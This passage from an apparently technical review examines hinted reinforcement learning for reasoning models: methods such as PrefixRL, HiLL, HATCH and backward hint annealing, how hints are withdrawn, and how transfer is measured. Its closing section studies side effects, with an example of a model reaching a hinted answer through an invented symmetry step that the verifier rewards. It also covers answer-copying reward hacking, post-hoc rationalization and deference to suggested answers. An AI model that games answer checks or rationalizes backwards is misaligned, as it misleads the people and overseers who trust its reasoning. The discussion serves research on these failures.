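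Performance improved first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on the plain problems. When the model trained only on very long openings, gains on plain problems appeared more slowly, but some were still measurable after 800 steps. This transfer to plain problems is the back-generalization that Agrawal and colleagues warn isn't guaranteed.

Some of this improvement comes from better finishing, which raises the plain success rate (p = ab) even if the model is no more likely to find the right start. To check whether the start changed as well, Setlur and colleagues tracked keywords for particular strategies on two hard problems. On one, the model initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem in almost 90% of its hinted responses, because many of the openings referred to it. Training made these mentions steadily rarer and made an approach based on a theorem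 of Dirichlet, which under 2% of responses had used at first, more common. The early parts of the plain responses changed in the same way, even though the model never trained on them.

According to the paper, stitching a learned ending onto an unchanged beginning can't fully explain transfer. Keyword counts on two problems are a crude measure, but they show that a model can learn a strategy different from the one in the hint, so transfer involves more than memorizing the hint.

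Transfer also depended on how closely the hint was related to the task. In another experiment, the model trained on one problem while its context contained a second problem with a full solution. When the same strategy could solve both, training raised the chance of solving the first problem within four attempts to 63%, and the chance of solving the second, when the model later saw it alone, was 60%. Ordinary training raised the chance for the first problem to only 18% and carried over little to the second. Training with an unrelated problem in the context gave about the same results as ordinary training. These figures come from just three problems.

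Setlur and colleagues also prove a consistency result for training on hinted and plain problems together. They assume that every solution is correct and that some setting of the model's weights would produce exactly these solutions. That policy gets the maximum reward on the plain problems and on any hinted version. Any policy that maximizes the combined reward must then get the maximum on both, so adding hinted problems doesn't change what counts as the best policy. The result doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy, and it doesn't apply when the plain problems are missing. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain back-generalization.

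The full method, PrefixRL, trains on one plain and three hinted versions of each problem. Each hint is the first 40% to 80% of a correct response that the base model produced after many attempts. With the same amount of computation, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the plain training problems was 45 points higher than the best rival method's for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

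The results with those long openings are hard to reconcile with the earlier version of POPE, in which short openings worked best. Giving the first quarter of the solution on every problem reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than training without hints. The type of solution may explain the difference. A quarter of a concise written solution may contain the main idea, while half of a model's own reasoning may be mostly exploration. The model can also produce its own reasoning without help, if rarely, which makes the third step easier. But that can't be the whole explanation, because openings written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama.

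### When easy problems get in the way

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding easier problems instead of hints made the model worse at the hard problems. Adding 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time reduced its accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2% (the fourth and sixth rows of the table). With POPE, accuracy on the hard problems stayed near 14%.

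They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier research on reinforcement learning. Easy problems produce mixed groups from the start, so they dominate the updates. As the model becomes more certain about how to solve them, it explores less on hard ones. The shared weights that let skills transfer between related problems also let unrelated problems interfere with each other.

Part of the drop may simply come from less practice on hard problems, which make up half of the smaller mixture but only a fifth of the larger one. But in the smaller mixture, progress on the hard problems levelled off, while it continued in the run without easy problems. Less practice alone would more naturally slow progress than make it level off.

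A test with one easy and one hard problem gives more direct evidence. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the model much slower to learn the hard one. For a closely related easy problem, the paper's text reports a slight speed-up, but a figure caption reports that learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Adding a hinted version of the hard problem led to faster learning than adding either easy problem.

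This seems to conflict with Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph results, where only adding smaller graphs worked. But their small graphs required exactly the same skill as the large ones, whereas two competition problems may have almost nothing in common. A hinted version of a problem is, in effect, an easier problem that is guaranteed to be related to the original.

The easy problems did help on the benchmarks, which are closer to them in difficulty. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mix, POPE made almost no difference on AIME, but on the harder HMMT it still gained 3.4 points on single attempts and 10.3 points over 16 attempts.

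### Measuring how much a success relies on the hint

POPE chooses short openings in the hope that they will transfer. HiLL instead penalizes its hint writer for hints that make correct rollouts much more probable than they would be on the plain prompt. For a correct rollout y, Xia and colleagues call the difference in log-probability hint reliance:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x,h) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

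A value of 0 means the hint did not change the rollout's probability, and a value of 5 means the hint made the rollout about 150 times more likely.

For a correct rollout, π(y|x, h) equals the success rate with the hint, q, times the rollout's share of the hinted successes. In the same way, π(y|x) equals the plain success rate, p, times the rollout's share of the plain successes. Taking logarithms and averaging over the hinted successes gives

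$$\bar\rho = \log\frac{q}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{hinted successes}\,\big\|\,\text{plain successes}\big)$$

The first term measures how much more often the model succeeds with the hint. The second measures how different those successes are from the ones it would have had alone, which follow the distribution π\*. A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$p \ge q\,e^{-\bar\rho}$$

Xia and colleagues read this as a guarantee that low reliance leads to strong transfer. The mathematics is correct, but it describes one policy at one moment. It assumes that q is above zero and uses averages over all possible successes, not a sample of eight. It includes no training step, so it can't show how an update on hinted rollouts will affect p.

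It also gives the weakest guarantee on the hardest problems. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, the first term is log 500, or 6.2, so reliance cannot be lower than that. The measure is more useful for comparing two hints for the same problem. If both give the same success rate, the first term is the same, and any difference in reliance comes from the kind of solution each hint produces.

### Two hints with the same success rate

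Suppose a model solves the pairs problem 1% of the time without help. Four-fifths of its successes come from factoring the equation, and one-fifth from trying values of x. About one success in 10,000 starts by stating the factored equation with no derivation.

Hint A is that such equations are often easier when one side is a product. With this hint, the model factors the equation in 90% of its rollouts and tries values in the other 10%, and each approach succeeds half the time. Hint B is the equation (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144. The model always copies this as its first line and then counts the divisors correctly half the time.

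| | Hint A | Hint B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the hint | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a group of eight is mixed | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| log(q/p) | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Difference from plain successes (KL) | 0.04 | 9.21 |
| Hint reliance | 3.95 | 13.12 |
| Lower bound on the plain success rate | 0.96% | 0.0001% |

With hint A, the update reinforces derivations that the model already writes occasionally on the plain prompt, so the third step of the argument can apply, whereas with hint B it reinforces a response that the model would write about once in a million attempts.

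The plain success rate is 1% in both columns because the policy is the same. The bound for hint B is very loose. Hint B could still help, since the model practises counting divisors and could use that skill whenever it finds the factored equation without the hint. High reliance therefore suggests that transfer may be poor, but doesn't rule it out.

### Training the hint writer

HiLL gives hints only when all eight plain rollouts fail. The hint writer, which starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads the problem, one of the failed rollouts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy generates eight rollouts with each. A valid hint then earns

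$$\big(1 - \hat q^{\,8} - (1-\hat q)^8\big)\cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho, 0)}{0.3}\right)$$

where q̂ is the success rate among its eight rollouts and ρ̂ is its measured reliance. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group, and the second reduces the reward for hints with high reliance. A hint that breaks the format or reveals the answer earns −0.2. The policy trains on the rollouts from the best hint, while the hint writer trains on all four rewards using GRPO.

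HiLL divides each rollout's reliance by its number of tokens to avoid penalizing long responses, but this weakens the penalty considerably. If the responses in the example had 200 tokens, the second factor would be 0.94 for hint A and 0.80 for hint B. With 2,000 tokens, it would be 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO can still act on a small difference if the four hints are otherwise equal, but a slightly different success rate could easily outweigh it. The inequality above no longer applies once reliance is divided by length.

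Even so, the penalty seems to help. The table gives average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and on two broader tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, math | Llama-3.2-3B, broader | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
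| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they differ only in the penalty. It adds between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Without it, reliance rose steadily during training, and with it, reliance stayed low. All three strengths of penalty that Xia and colleagues tried on Llama beat having none. The lead over SAGE is harder to interpret, since SAGE's policy writes its own hints and HiLL uses a separate model that is probably better at mathematics. HiLL also took 3.8 times as long per step as plain GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen. (Later papers use HiLL as a baseline for methods that try to prevent hint dependence.)

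The penalty made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, HiLL's hint was 18 words long and suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The version without the penalty used 108 words to define the points and explain which equations to write. The policy succeeded in 13% of rollouts with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

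Another of the paper's examples shows that the measure can miss a leaked answer. The task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The correct answer is exactly 25. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 "yielding a result just above 25". The paper presents this as a conceptual hint, but it practically gives away the answer and gets it slightly wrong. A leaked number may change the probability of only a few tokens, so dividing by the length of the response makes the leak hard to detect.

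Xia and colleagues also found that introducing a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the policy to write "Given the hint", which it would rarely write on a plain prompt. HiLL therefore adds the hint directly after the question.

### Transfer to other problems

A model can get better at the plain versions of its training problems without getting better at new ones. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far learning spreads from 64 programming problems. They tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the same problems in another programming language, the same tasks with a new story, different problems of the same type, and unrelated problems.

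Researchers compared methods at points in training where the model did equally well on the 64 training problems. Gains from plain GRPO carried over considerably to unrelated problems. When the model's success rate on the training problems had reached 71%, its success rate on unrelated problems had risen from 22% to 34%. With GRPO plus hints, the model learned the training problems faster but improved less on unrelated ones, possibly because it reached the same training score after fewer updates and so had less general practice. The comparison still suggests that rapid progress on hinted problems can overstate how much the model has learned.

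*What Outcome RL Buys* reports a more discouraging result, on physics problems that a model with 8 billion parameters almost never solved. The hard part of such problems is often the setup, which means choosing the physical principles and the quantities that matter. The paper tests five ways of supplying this setup during training, including as a hint, as a teacher's derivation and as a question for the model to answer. Supplying it changed how the model behaved in training, but gave no clear improvement over plain reinforcement learning on new problems.

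The limited gains on new problems came from finishing more responses within the token limit, while accuracy among finished responses stayed flat. Finishing more often could also explain some of PrefixRL's gains, since its responses to plain problems became shorter than those of a model trained without hints. The physics experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. In that experiment, the reward raised a problem's success rate only after the model had sampled a success on that problem, as expected from the fourth step of the argument.

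## Dependence on hints and how to withdraw them

To measure hint dependence, researchers have to test the model with and without hints, both before and after training. Suppose two models give these results:

| | Plain prompts, before | Hinted prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Hinted prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 48% | 90% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 37% | 90% |

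The gap between accuracy with and without hints starts at 20 points and grows to 42 for model A and 53 for model B. But model A also solves more problems without hints than it did at the start, and only model B solves fewer. A widening gap is therefore just a warning sign, and the change in accuracy without hints matters more.

Even model A may have done worse than it would have without hints. The hints lowered its score by four points if the same amount of training on plain prompts would have taken it to 52%, but raised it by five if plain training would have reached only 43%. A fair test therefore needs a third model that trains for as long without hints.

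The reward during hinted training doesn't show any of this, because it measures accuracy on hinted prompts, which is 90% for both models. It also tends to rise when hints get longer and fall when they get shorter, whatever happens to the model's own ability. For methods that try the plain prompt first, such as SAGE, the success rate of those first rollouts is a better measure and is already in the training logs. But it covers only the training problems, and hints can speed up progress on those more than on others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 64 programming problems, the model reached about 60% on the training problems after 60 or 70 steps with hints and 170 without.

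*PATS* (2026) measures probabilities instead of answers, using ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that a model carries out through text. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, one with written advice in its prompts and one without. It then took 24 successful attempts that the initial model had made with the advice, removed the advice from the prompt, and computed the probability each trained model assigned to them. The model trained with advice assigned them higher probabilities, which suggests that it had absorbed some of what the advice recommended. However, the test favors that model, since it had trained on attempts of the same kind. A model can also assign a fairly high probability to a good solution and still rarely complete one itself.

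### When the reward rises and the results get worse

Hinted reward can mislead in practice too. In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question, which is often harder for them than reasoning in English. In a pilot study with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they added a fixed portion of a stronger model's reasoning to each prompt, in the same language as the question. The training reward was higher than with plain GRPO, but the model did worse on test questions without hints.

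Two other common signs of progress were misleading. The model's entropy stayed higher than with plain GRPO, and researchers often take high entropy to mean that a model is still exploring. Its responses also grew longer, as they often do when reasoning improves, but much of the extra text was repetition.

### Hinted reward shift

*Teach to Learn* (September 2026) offers an explanation for such results, which it calls hinted reward shift. On problems that the model always fails, only the hinted rollouts can produce mixed groups. A large part of each update may therefore come from hinted prompts, whether or not this improves performance on plain ones. When Qwen3-8B was trained this way, the average magnitude of the advantages on hinted rollouts remained similar to, or larger than, that on plain rollouts.

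Whether hinted updates help on plain prompts depends on their direction. Let $g_{\text{plain}}$ and $g_{\text{hinted}}$ be the gradients of the reward on plain and hinted prompts, and θ the angle between them. A small step of size η along the hinted gradient changes the plain reward by about

$$\eta\; g_{\text{plain}} \cdot g_{\text{hinted}} = \eta\,\|g_{\text{plain}}\|\,\|g_{\text{hinted}}\|\cos\theta$$

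When the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, a step improves the plain reward half as much as an equally long step in the best direction for that reward. At 90 degrees, the step doesn't improve it, and at larger angles the step lowers it. Over the first 50 training steps, the angle was often close to 90 degrees.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A gradient for this model has billions of components, and noisy estimates of such gradients tend to be nearly orthogonal even when the true directions agree. The two gradients also come from different problems, because a problem gets hints only when its plain rollouts provide no gradient. Measuring the angle between the gradients from two batches of plain prompts would show how much of the effect is noise. An angle of 90 degrees could also explain why hinted updates don't help, but not why they would cause a decline.

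Varying the number of hints gives more direct evidence of harm. When each failed problem got several hints, with a group of rollouts for each hint, accuracy on plain prompts rose quickly and later fell. It rose more slowly but kept rising when each failed problem got only one hint. Extra hinted practice therefore seems most useful early on, when plain rollouts give the model little to learn from.

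### How HATCH reduces the weight of hints

The paper's remedy is HATCH, short for Hint-Annealed Self-Teaching. The policy first generates eight plain rollouts for each problem. If they all fail, it reads the reference solution, writes four hints and generates eight rollouts with each. HATCH trains on all four groups, using the hinted update, but multiplies their advantages by a weight β:

$$p = \frac{\text{unsolved}}{\text{unsolved} + \text{partly solved}}, \qquad \beta = \operatorname{clip}(\kappa\, p^{\gamma},\, 0,\, 1)$$

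"Unsolved" is the share of problems whose plain rollouts all failed, and "partly solved" is the share with both successes and failures. Both are running averages over recent steps. The constant κ sets the overall strength of the hinted updates, γ determines how sharply they fade, and clip keeps β between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 5, the best of three values tried, and κ is 1. Early in training, 50% of the problems are unsolved and 30% are partly solved, so p is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the weight β is 0.625^5, or about 0.095. Later, 20% are unsolved and 50% are partly solved, so p is about 0.286 and β is about 0.002, smaller by a factor of 50.

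A weight of 0.095 reduces the influence of hinted rollouts less than it appears to, because there are so many of them. In a batch of 128 problems, the 64 unsolved ones lead to 2,048 hinted rollouts, while the 38 or so that are partly solved provide only about 300 plain rollouts with non-zero advantages. If every hinted group is mixed, informative hinted rollouts outnumber informative plain ones by nearly seven to one, and multiplying by 0.095 reduces their combined weight to a little under two-thirds of that of the plain rollouts.

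The formula doesn't guarantee that the weight keeps falling, because it leaves out problems that the model always solves. If the model never solves 10% of problems, sometimes solves 5% and always solves the rest, p is 0.67 and β rises to 0.13. That may be reasonable, since the remaining problems are the ones that need help.

HATCH also trains the policy to write better hints. A hint's reward depends on how much it raises the success rate and on HiLL's measure of hint reliance. But the gradient for writing hints often points partly against the gradient for solving problems. When this happens, HATCH removes the opposing part. For example, if the solving gradient is (1, 0) and the writing gradient is (−0.3, 0.4), HATCH changes the writing gradient to (0, 0.4). The combined update is then (1, 0.4) instead of (0.7, 0.4).

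### What HATCH achieved

The next table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, without hints. All methods used the same 9,800 training problems, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.49% | 32.24% | 38.02% |
| Plain GRPO | 5.39% | 36.43% | 47.58% |
| QuestA | 6.07% | 37.01% | 49.07% |
| HiLL | 5.74% | 37.15% | 49.44% |
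| HATCH | 7.09% | 39.99% | 53.76% |

The 8B model's gain is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. Six of the nine benchmarks are competitions with few problems, and the biggest gains over GRPO are on these. But HATCH also beat GRPO by four to five points on each of the three larger sets. HATCH generates far more rollouts than plain GRPO, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. It reached each accuracy level up to about 49% in fewer GPU-hours than HiLL, which also generates many extra rollouts.

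Experiments with altered versions on Qwen3-8B show how much the weighting matters:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full HATCH | 53.76% |
| No removal of opposing gradients | 51.93% |
| Weight falls exponentially in stages | 51.25% |
| No training in hint writing | 50.16% |
| Weight falls linearly | 48.25% |
| Weight stays fixed | 44.96% |

With a fixed weight, the model did better than before training but worse than plain GRPO. Model A also did worse than a plain-trained model. The test used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on plain prompts, so the score wouldn't show any decline after that point.

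Full HATCH and the fixed-weight version differ only in the weighting schedule, so the 8.8-point difference between them is strong evidence that the schedule matters within this system. The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret because the fixed-weight version also trains on four hinted groups per failed problem and trains the policy to write hints, and either could have lowered its score. A small fixed weight might also have worked better than a large one. HiLL's results don't suggest that hints at full weight always do worse than no hints, since it uses them without fading and still beat GRPO by nearly two points.

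Fading also seems to make it safe to use more hints. Without β, extra hints had led to an early rise in performance and a later decline. With β, versions with two or four hinted groups per failed problem reached about 51% by step 220, while a version with one group stayed near 44%, which shows that the weighting isn't enough by itself.

### QuestA's two stages

HATCH gives hinted rollouts less weight, while most other methods shorten or remove the hints. QuestA starts by adding the first half of a worked solution to each question, and later adds only the first quarter. *QuestA* tested this on Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason. Each trained version below had 2,000 steps of training.

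| | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.14% |
| Half the solution throughout | 60.26% |
| No hints | 60.44% |
| Half for 100 steps, then a quarter for 1,900 | 63.26% |

Constant long hints worked no better or worse than no hints, while the two-stage version gained almost three points. After 1,100 steps, the two-stage version had already passed the final score of the version without hints. Adding a third stage with no hints did not improve the score further.

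The reason may be that the second stage was already close to training without hints. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of about 26,000 problems when it had no hints. That number fell to 3,155 when the model was given a quarter of the solution, and to 143 when it was given half. Going from half to a quarter therefore removed most of the help.

This makes it less clear where the advantage over plain training comes from. It could come from the first 100 steps, which are only 5% of the run, or from the few hundred problems that become solvable when the model is given a quarter of the solution.

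The two-stage version's lead over constant long hints may also come partly from training on more problems. At each stage, QuestA keeps only problems that the model solves at most four times in eight attempts with the current hint. Based on counts for the untrained model, about 1,850 problems would pass this test with half the solution as a hint, and about 10,650 with a quarter. The second number was probably smaller in practice because the model had improved by then, but the two-stage version still probably trained on several times as many problems.

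### Removing the least useful pieces first

When the hint is the opening of a solution, shortening it removes the last steps first, and these may be the ones the model needs most. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a stronger model to divide the solution into pieces and score each one for how hard it is to find and how much the rest of the solution depends on it. The method, PieceHint, starts each problem with the most valuable pieces as hints. After a set number of visits to the problem, it removes the least valuable remaining piece, and it continues until none are left.

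For the problem of counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, the hint might start with three steps: clear the fractions, add 144 to both sides, and count the divisors. The model would probably lose the advice about fractions first and the advice to add 144 last.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Nemotron-1.5B rose from 55.5% to 62.6% with PieceHint, and to 60.8% when the hint pieces were kept throughout training. Even with fixed hints, then, the model did much better on plain prompts than it had before training. The comparison doesn't include a version trained without hints, so we can't tell from it whether fixed hints were better than none. PieceHint also excludes problems that the model never solves unaided, which limits the danger of withdrawing hints too soon.

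The schedule depends only on how many times the model has visited a problem, so the problem loses its hints even if the model is still failing it. Fang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that a schedule based on the model's progress might work better.

### Schedules that depend on difficulty

The Chinese company Baidu used fading hints to train ERNIE 5.0, a large model that handles text, images and sound. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the prompt includes the opening of a reasoning trace, and the fraction revealed at training step t is

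$$p_{\text{hint}}(t) = p_{\text{initial}}\, e^{-\gamma\, t\, s}$$

where s is the model's success score on that problem before reinforcement learning and γ sets the speed of the decay. Suppose training starts with half the reasoning revealed and γ is 0.01. After 200 steps, a problem with a score of 0.5 has 18% of the reasoning left, and a problem with a score of 0.1 has 41%.

If a problem's initial score is 0, the exponent is always 0 and the problem keeps its full hint for the whole run. The model therefore never has to work without hints on the problems where it most needs them. Because the formula uses only the initial score, the full hint stays even if the model later learns to solve the problem. Updating the score during training would fix this. The report's stated aim is a gradual transition to unaided exploration, but its formula doesn't achieve that for the hardest problems.

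The report also does not test what the hints contribute. In its one example, a geometry problem about a shape with 24 corners, the revealed reasoning mostly restates the question and adds that the corners are evenly spaced on a circle. An opening like this may help very little, even if it makes up a noticeable fraction of the trace.

Fan and colleagues' method, LANG, sets the schedule by language. Its hints start with the complete reasoning trace, and the fraction revealed falls along a cosine curve:

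$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where T is the step at which the hints end. A quarter of the way there, the prompt still includes 85% of the trace. Halfway there it includes 50%, and at three-quarters it includes 15%. Hints therefore stay long at first, shrink quickly in the middle and disappear gently.

LANG divides languages into three tiers by how much training text is available, and stops giving hints to a tier once enough of its problems produce mixed groups of rollouts, with some correct and some incorrect. Languages with little text tend to keep their hints longer. But LANG measures the share of mixed groups on prompts that still have hints, so a high share may only mean that the hints work. The measure also doesn't distinguish problems the model always solves with the hint from problems it never solves, because neither kind produces a mixed group.

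With Qwen2.5-7B, LANG answered 28.6% of problems correctly and in the right language on a test covering ten languages, compared with 26.3% for GRPO with a reward for using the right language. LANG's cosine schedule for withdrawing hints did better than a linear or an exponential one, and keeping the full hints throughout reduced performance. But in HATCH, a staged exponential schedule beat a linear one, so the best schedule probably depends on the rest of the method.

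### Backward hint annealing

In *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR*, Xie, Lin and Yang (2026) withdraw hints according to how well the model does with them. Their method, backward hint annealing, is named after an algorithm that Salimans and Chen published in 2018. That algorithm taught a program to play a video game by starting it near the end of a successful demonstration and then moving the starting point further back. In backward hint annealing, the model starts with most of a solution and gradually has to write more of it.

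The solutions come from GPT-OSS-120B, which is given several of the policy's own attempts and writes a correct solution in a similar style. The training program sorts the problems into 100 buckets by solution length. Each bucket starts with 90% of the solution revealed. Whenever the policy's success rate on a bucket's hinted problems reaches about 64%, the program reduces the revealed share for that bucket by five percentage points. After 18 reductions, the bucket has no hints left.

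A single schedule for all problems worked badly. As the shared hint length fell, harder problems lost their hints before the model was ready, and whole groups of rollouts began to fail again. A separate schedule for each problem would avoid this, but eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of each problem's success rate. Grouping problems into buckets by solution length, as a proxy for difficulty, is a compromise between the two.

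The estimates are still noisy. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 64% by adding a margin for sampling error to 50%, assuming about 51 rollouts per bucket. In their default setting, only a quarter of the problems get hints at a time, which leaves about 13 rollouts per bucket, from one or two problems. The same calculation would give a threshold of about 77%. The program can withdraw help too soon after a lucky result, and it cannot correct the mistake because it never lengthens a hint again.

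### Why some rollouts go without hints from the start

Hint dropout removes the hint from the other three-quarters of the problems. Each time a problem comes up, the program leaves out the hint with a fixed probability. When it does, all eight rollouts use the plain prompt. POPE also mixes hinted and plain prompts.

Without dropout, the model would get no plain prompts until a bucket ran out of hints. It could spend much of the run learning to continue solutions it was given, with little practice at starting its own. Plain rollouts from the start of the run let it apply what it has learned from hinted ones and reinforce any complete solutions it finds. Xie and colleagues also add these solutions to the pool of possible hints, so some later hints are in the model's own words.

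The table shows average scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base at several dropout rates, tested without hints on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. The last row is DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards zero-signal groups and samples more problems to replace them.

| Chance of leaving out the hint | One attempt | Any of 2,048 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 70.0% |
| 0% | 6.4% | 68.9% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 68.9% |
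| 50% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| 75% | 9.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% (DAPO) | 8.2% | 65.6% |

When every problem came with a hint (zero dropout), accuracy on single attempts was lower than with no hints, even though the program still shortened the hints as the model improved. Shortening the hints therefore didn't prevent dependence by itself. The lack of practice without hints may not fully explain the lower accuracy, because setting dropout to zero also keeps the model's own solutions out of the hint pool.

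The column for 2,048 attempts is harder to interpret because random guessing would find the right AIME answer within that many attempts 87% of the time. A high score may just mean that the model's answers vary a lot.

BREAD searches for a suitable hint length for each problem. Over the first quarter of training, only 8.3% of its problems ended with no correct rollout, compared with 56.1% for backward hint annealing and 63.5% for DAPO. Yet its average single-attempt accuracy was 8.4%, barely above DAPO's. Xie and colleagues found that BREAD kept using longer hints and that its accuracy on prompts without hints stalled later in training. The hints produced many mixed groups, but the model learned little from them that it could use without hints.

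Another version added a limit to a BREAD-style search, so that the longest hint allowed shrank steadily to zero. It averaged 9.5%, close to the 9.8% for backward hint annealing. But early in training, it had to sample 6.2 batches of candidate problems per update, while backward hint annealing needed 2.3. The gains on single attempts didn't extend to Llama-3.2-1B, which averaged about 1% with either backward hint annealing or DAPO.

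## Side effects on reasoning and honesty

When a hinted rollout succeeds, the update reinforces everything in it, including any bad arguments and misleading statements. This could teach a model to reason backwards from a known answer, to defer to suggestions, or to hide how it reached an answer. The model could also learn useful skills that it applies only when given a hint. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from fine-tuning or from models that were never trained with hints.

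### Reasoning backwards

Suppose a model must count the ordered pairs of positive integers with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, and the hint is "The answer is 15." The model factors the equation correctly but counts only 12 of the 15 divisors of 144, then adds three more "by symmetry" to reach 15. The verifier checks only the final number, so this rollout gets a reward of 1, while another rollout that makes the same mistake but reports 12 gets 0. The update then reinforces the invented symmetry step.

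The evidence from hinted reinforcement learning concerns a cruder fault, in which models copy bare answers. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their tests measured accuracy but not the quality of the reasoning.

In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written with and without the answer. They trained a model to detect forged text, images and videos and to locate the altered parts. In one version, strong models saw the true label and wrote reasoning that led to it. In the main version, a smaller model wrote its own reasoning without seeing the label, and the researchers kept the responses that reached the right verdict and that another model judged sound.

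For the examples that the smaller model kept getting wrong, one strong model wrote reasoning with access to the label, a second rewrote it as if the answer were unknown, and a third checked the result. These examples made up about 15% of the fine-tuning data. The next table gives average scores after fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning stage.

| Reasoning used for fine-tuning | Detecting forgeries (four tests) | Locating them (three tests) |
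|---|---|---|
| Written with the label in view | 84.3 | 50.1 |
| Written without the label | 85.2 | 53.6 |
| Written without the label, plus rewritten reasoning for hard examples | 90.9 | 59.1 |

Shen and colleagues compare the first row with the last and attribute the gap to hindsight bias. But the second row is only slightly better than the first, so most of the advantage came from adding the rewritten reasoning, which also started from the label. The second row is also at a disadvantage because it leaves out the hard examples. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the harm from seeing the label, but it suggests that reasoning written from a known answer can be good training data after rewriting and checking.

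Simply telling the writer to hide the answer seems to work less well. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a model relies on a visible answer a while it writes reasoning y for a question x:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})-H(\cdot\mid x,a,y_{<t})\Big]$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. If two words are equally likely before the model sees the answer, the entropy is 0.69. If seeing the answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33, so this token contributes about 0.37.

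When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its text contained slightly fewer of the answer's words, but its normalized score on this measure rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. That explanation is speculative, but the measurement shows that removing the visible signs of an answer doesn't remove its influence.

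Their alternative is to have the model write an abstract outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, and then write the reasoning from the outline. This lowered the score to 33.3. It also gave better results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the reasoning and tested it on AIME 2025:

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| Reasoning written with the answer in view | 33.3% |
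| The same, with an instruction to hide the answer | 35.0% |
| Reasoning written from an outline | 40.0% |
| The same, from a teacher trained to write outlines | 44.2% |

Seeing the answers may explain only part of the fall from 70.0% to 33.3%. The training questions came from general chat and included little competition mathematics, so fine-tuning on any reasoning about them might have lowered the score. Peng and colleagues did compare the two kinds of data in a smaller test on general chat questions, where ordinary reasoning scored 45.2 and reasoning written with the answer in view scored 44.0.

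The risk probably also depends on the task. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested how models respond to hints without training them on any. The models often kept their original answers on algebra word problems, but on commonsense questions they more often produced reasoning that led to the suggested answer, perhaps because almost any answer to such a question can be made to sound plausible. Asking a model to explain an answer already placed in its response had the strongest effect.

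Backward reasoning can also arise without hints. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), a model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on medical questions it had already seen in earlier training. Afterward, the reasoning in its correct responses was worse than before. The paper attributes this to shortcuts through memorized answers, which work much like unintended hints. Its remedy, which uses hints, outperformed the other methods tested.

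### Deference to suggestions

Following a hindsight hint usually pays, so a model might learn to trust any suggestion in its prompt, including a user's wrong guess.

Suggested answers already sway language models to a surprising degree. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested three small reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. The researchers chose the suggested answers regardless of correctness, and sampled each model's answer to each question 200 or 500 times with and without the suggestion.

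They measured the effect in log-odds. An answer with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), and a suggestion that adds Δ changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

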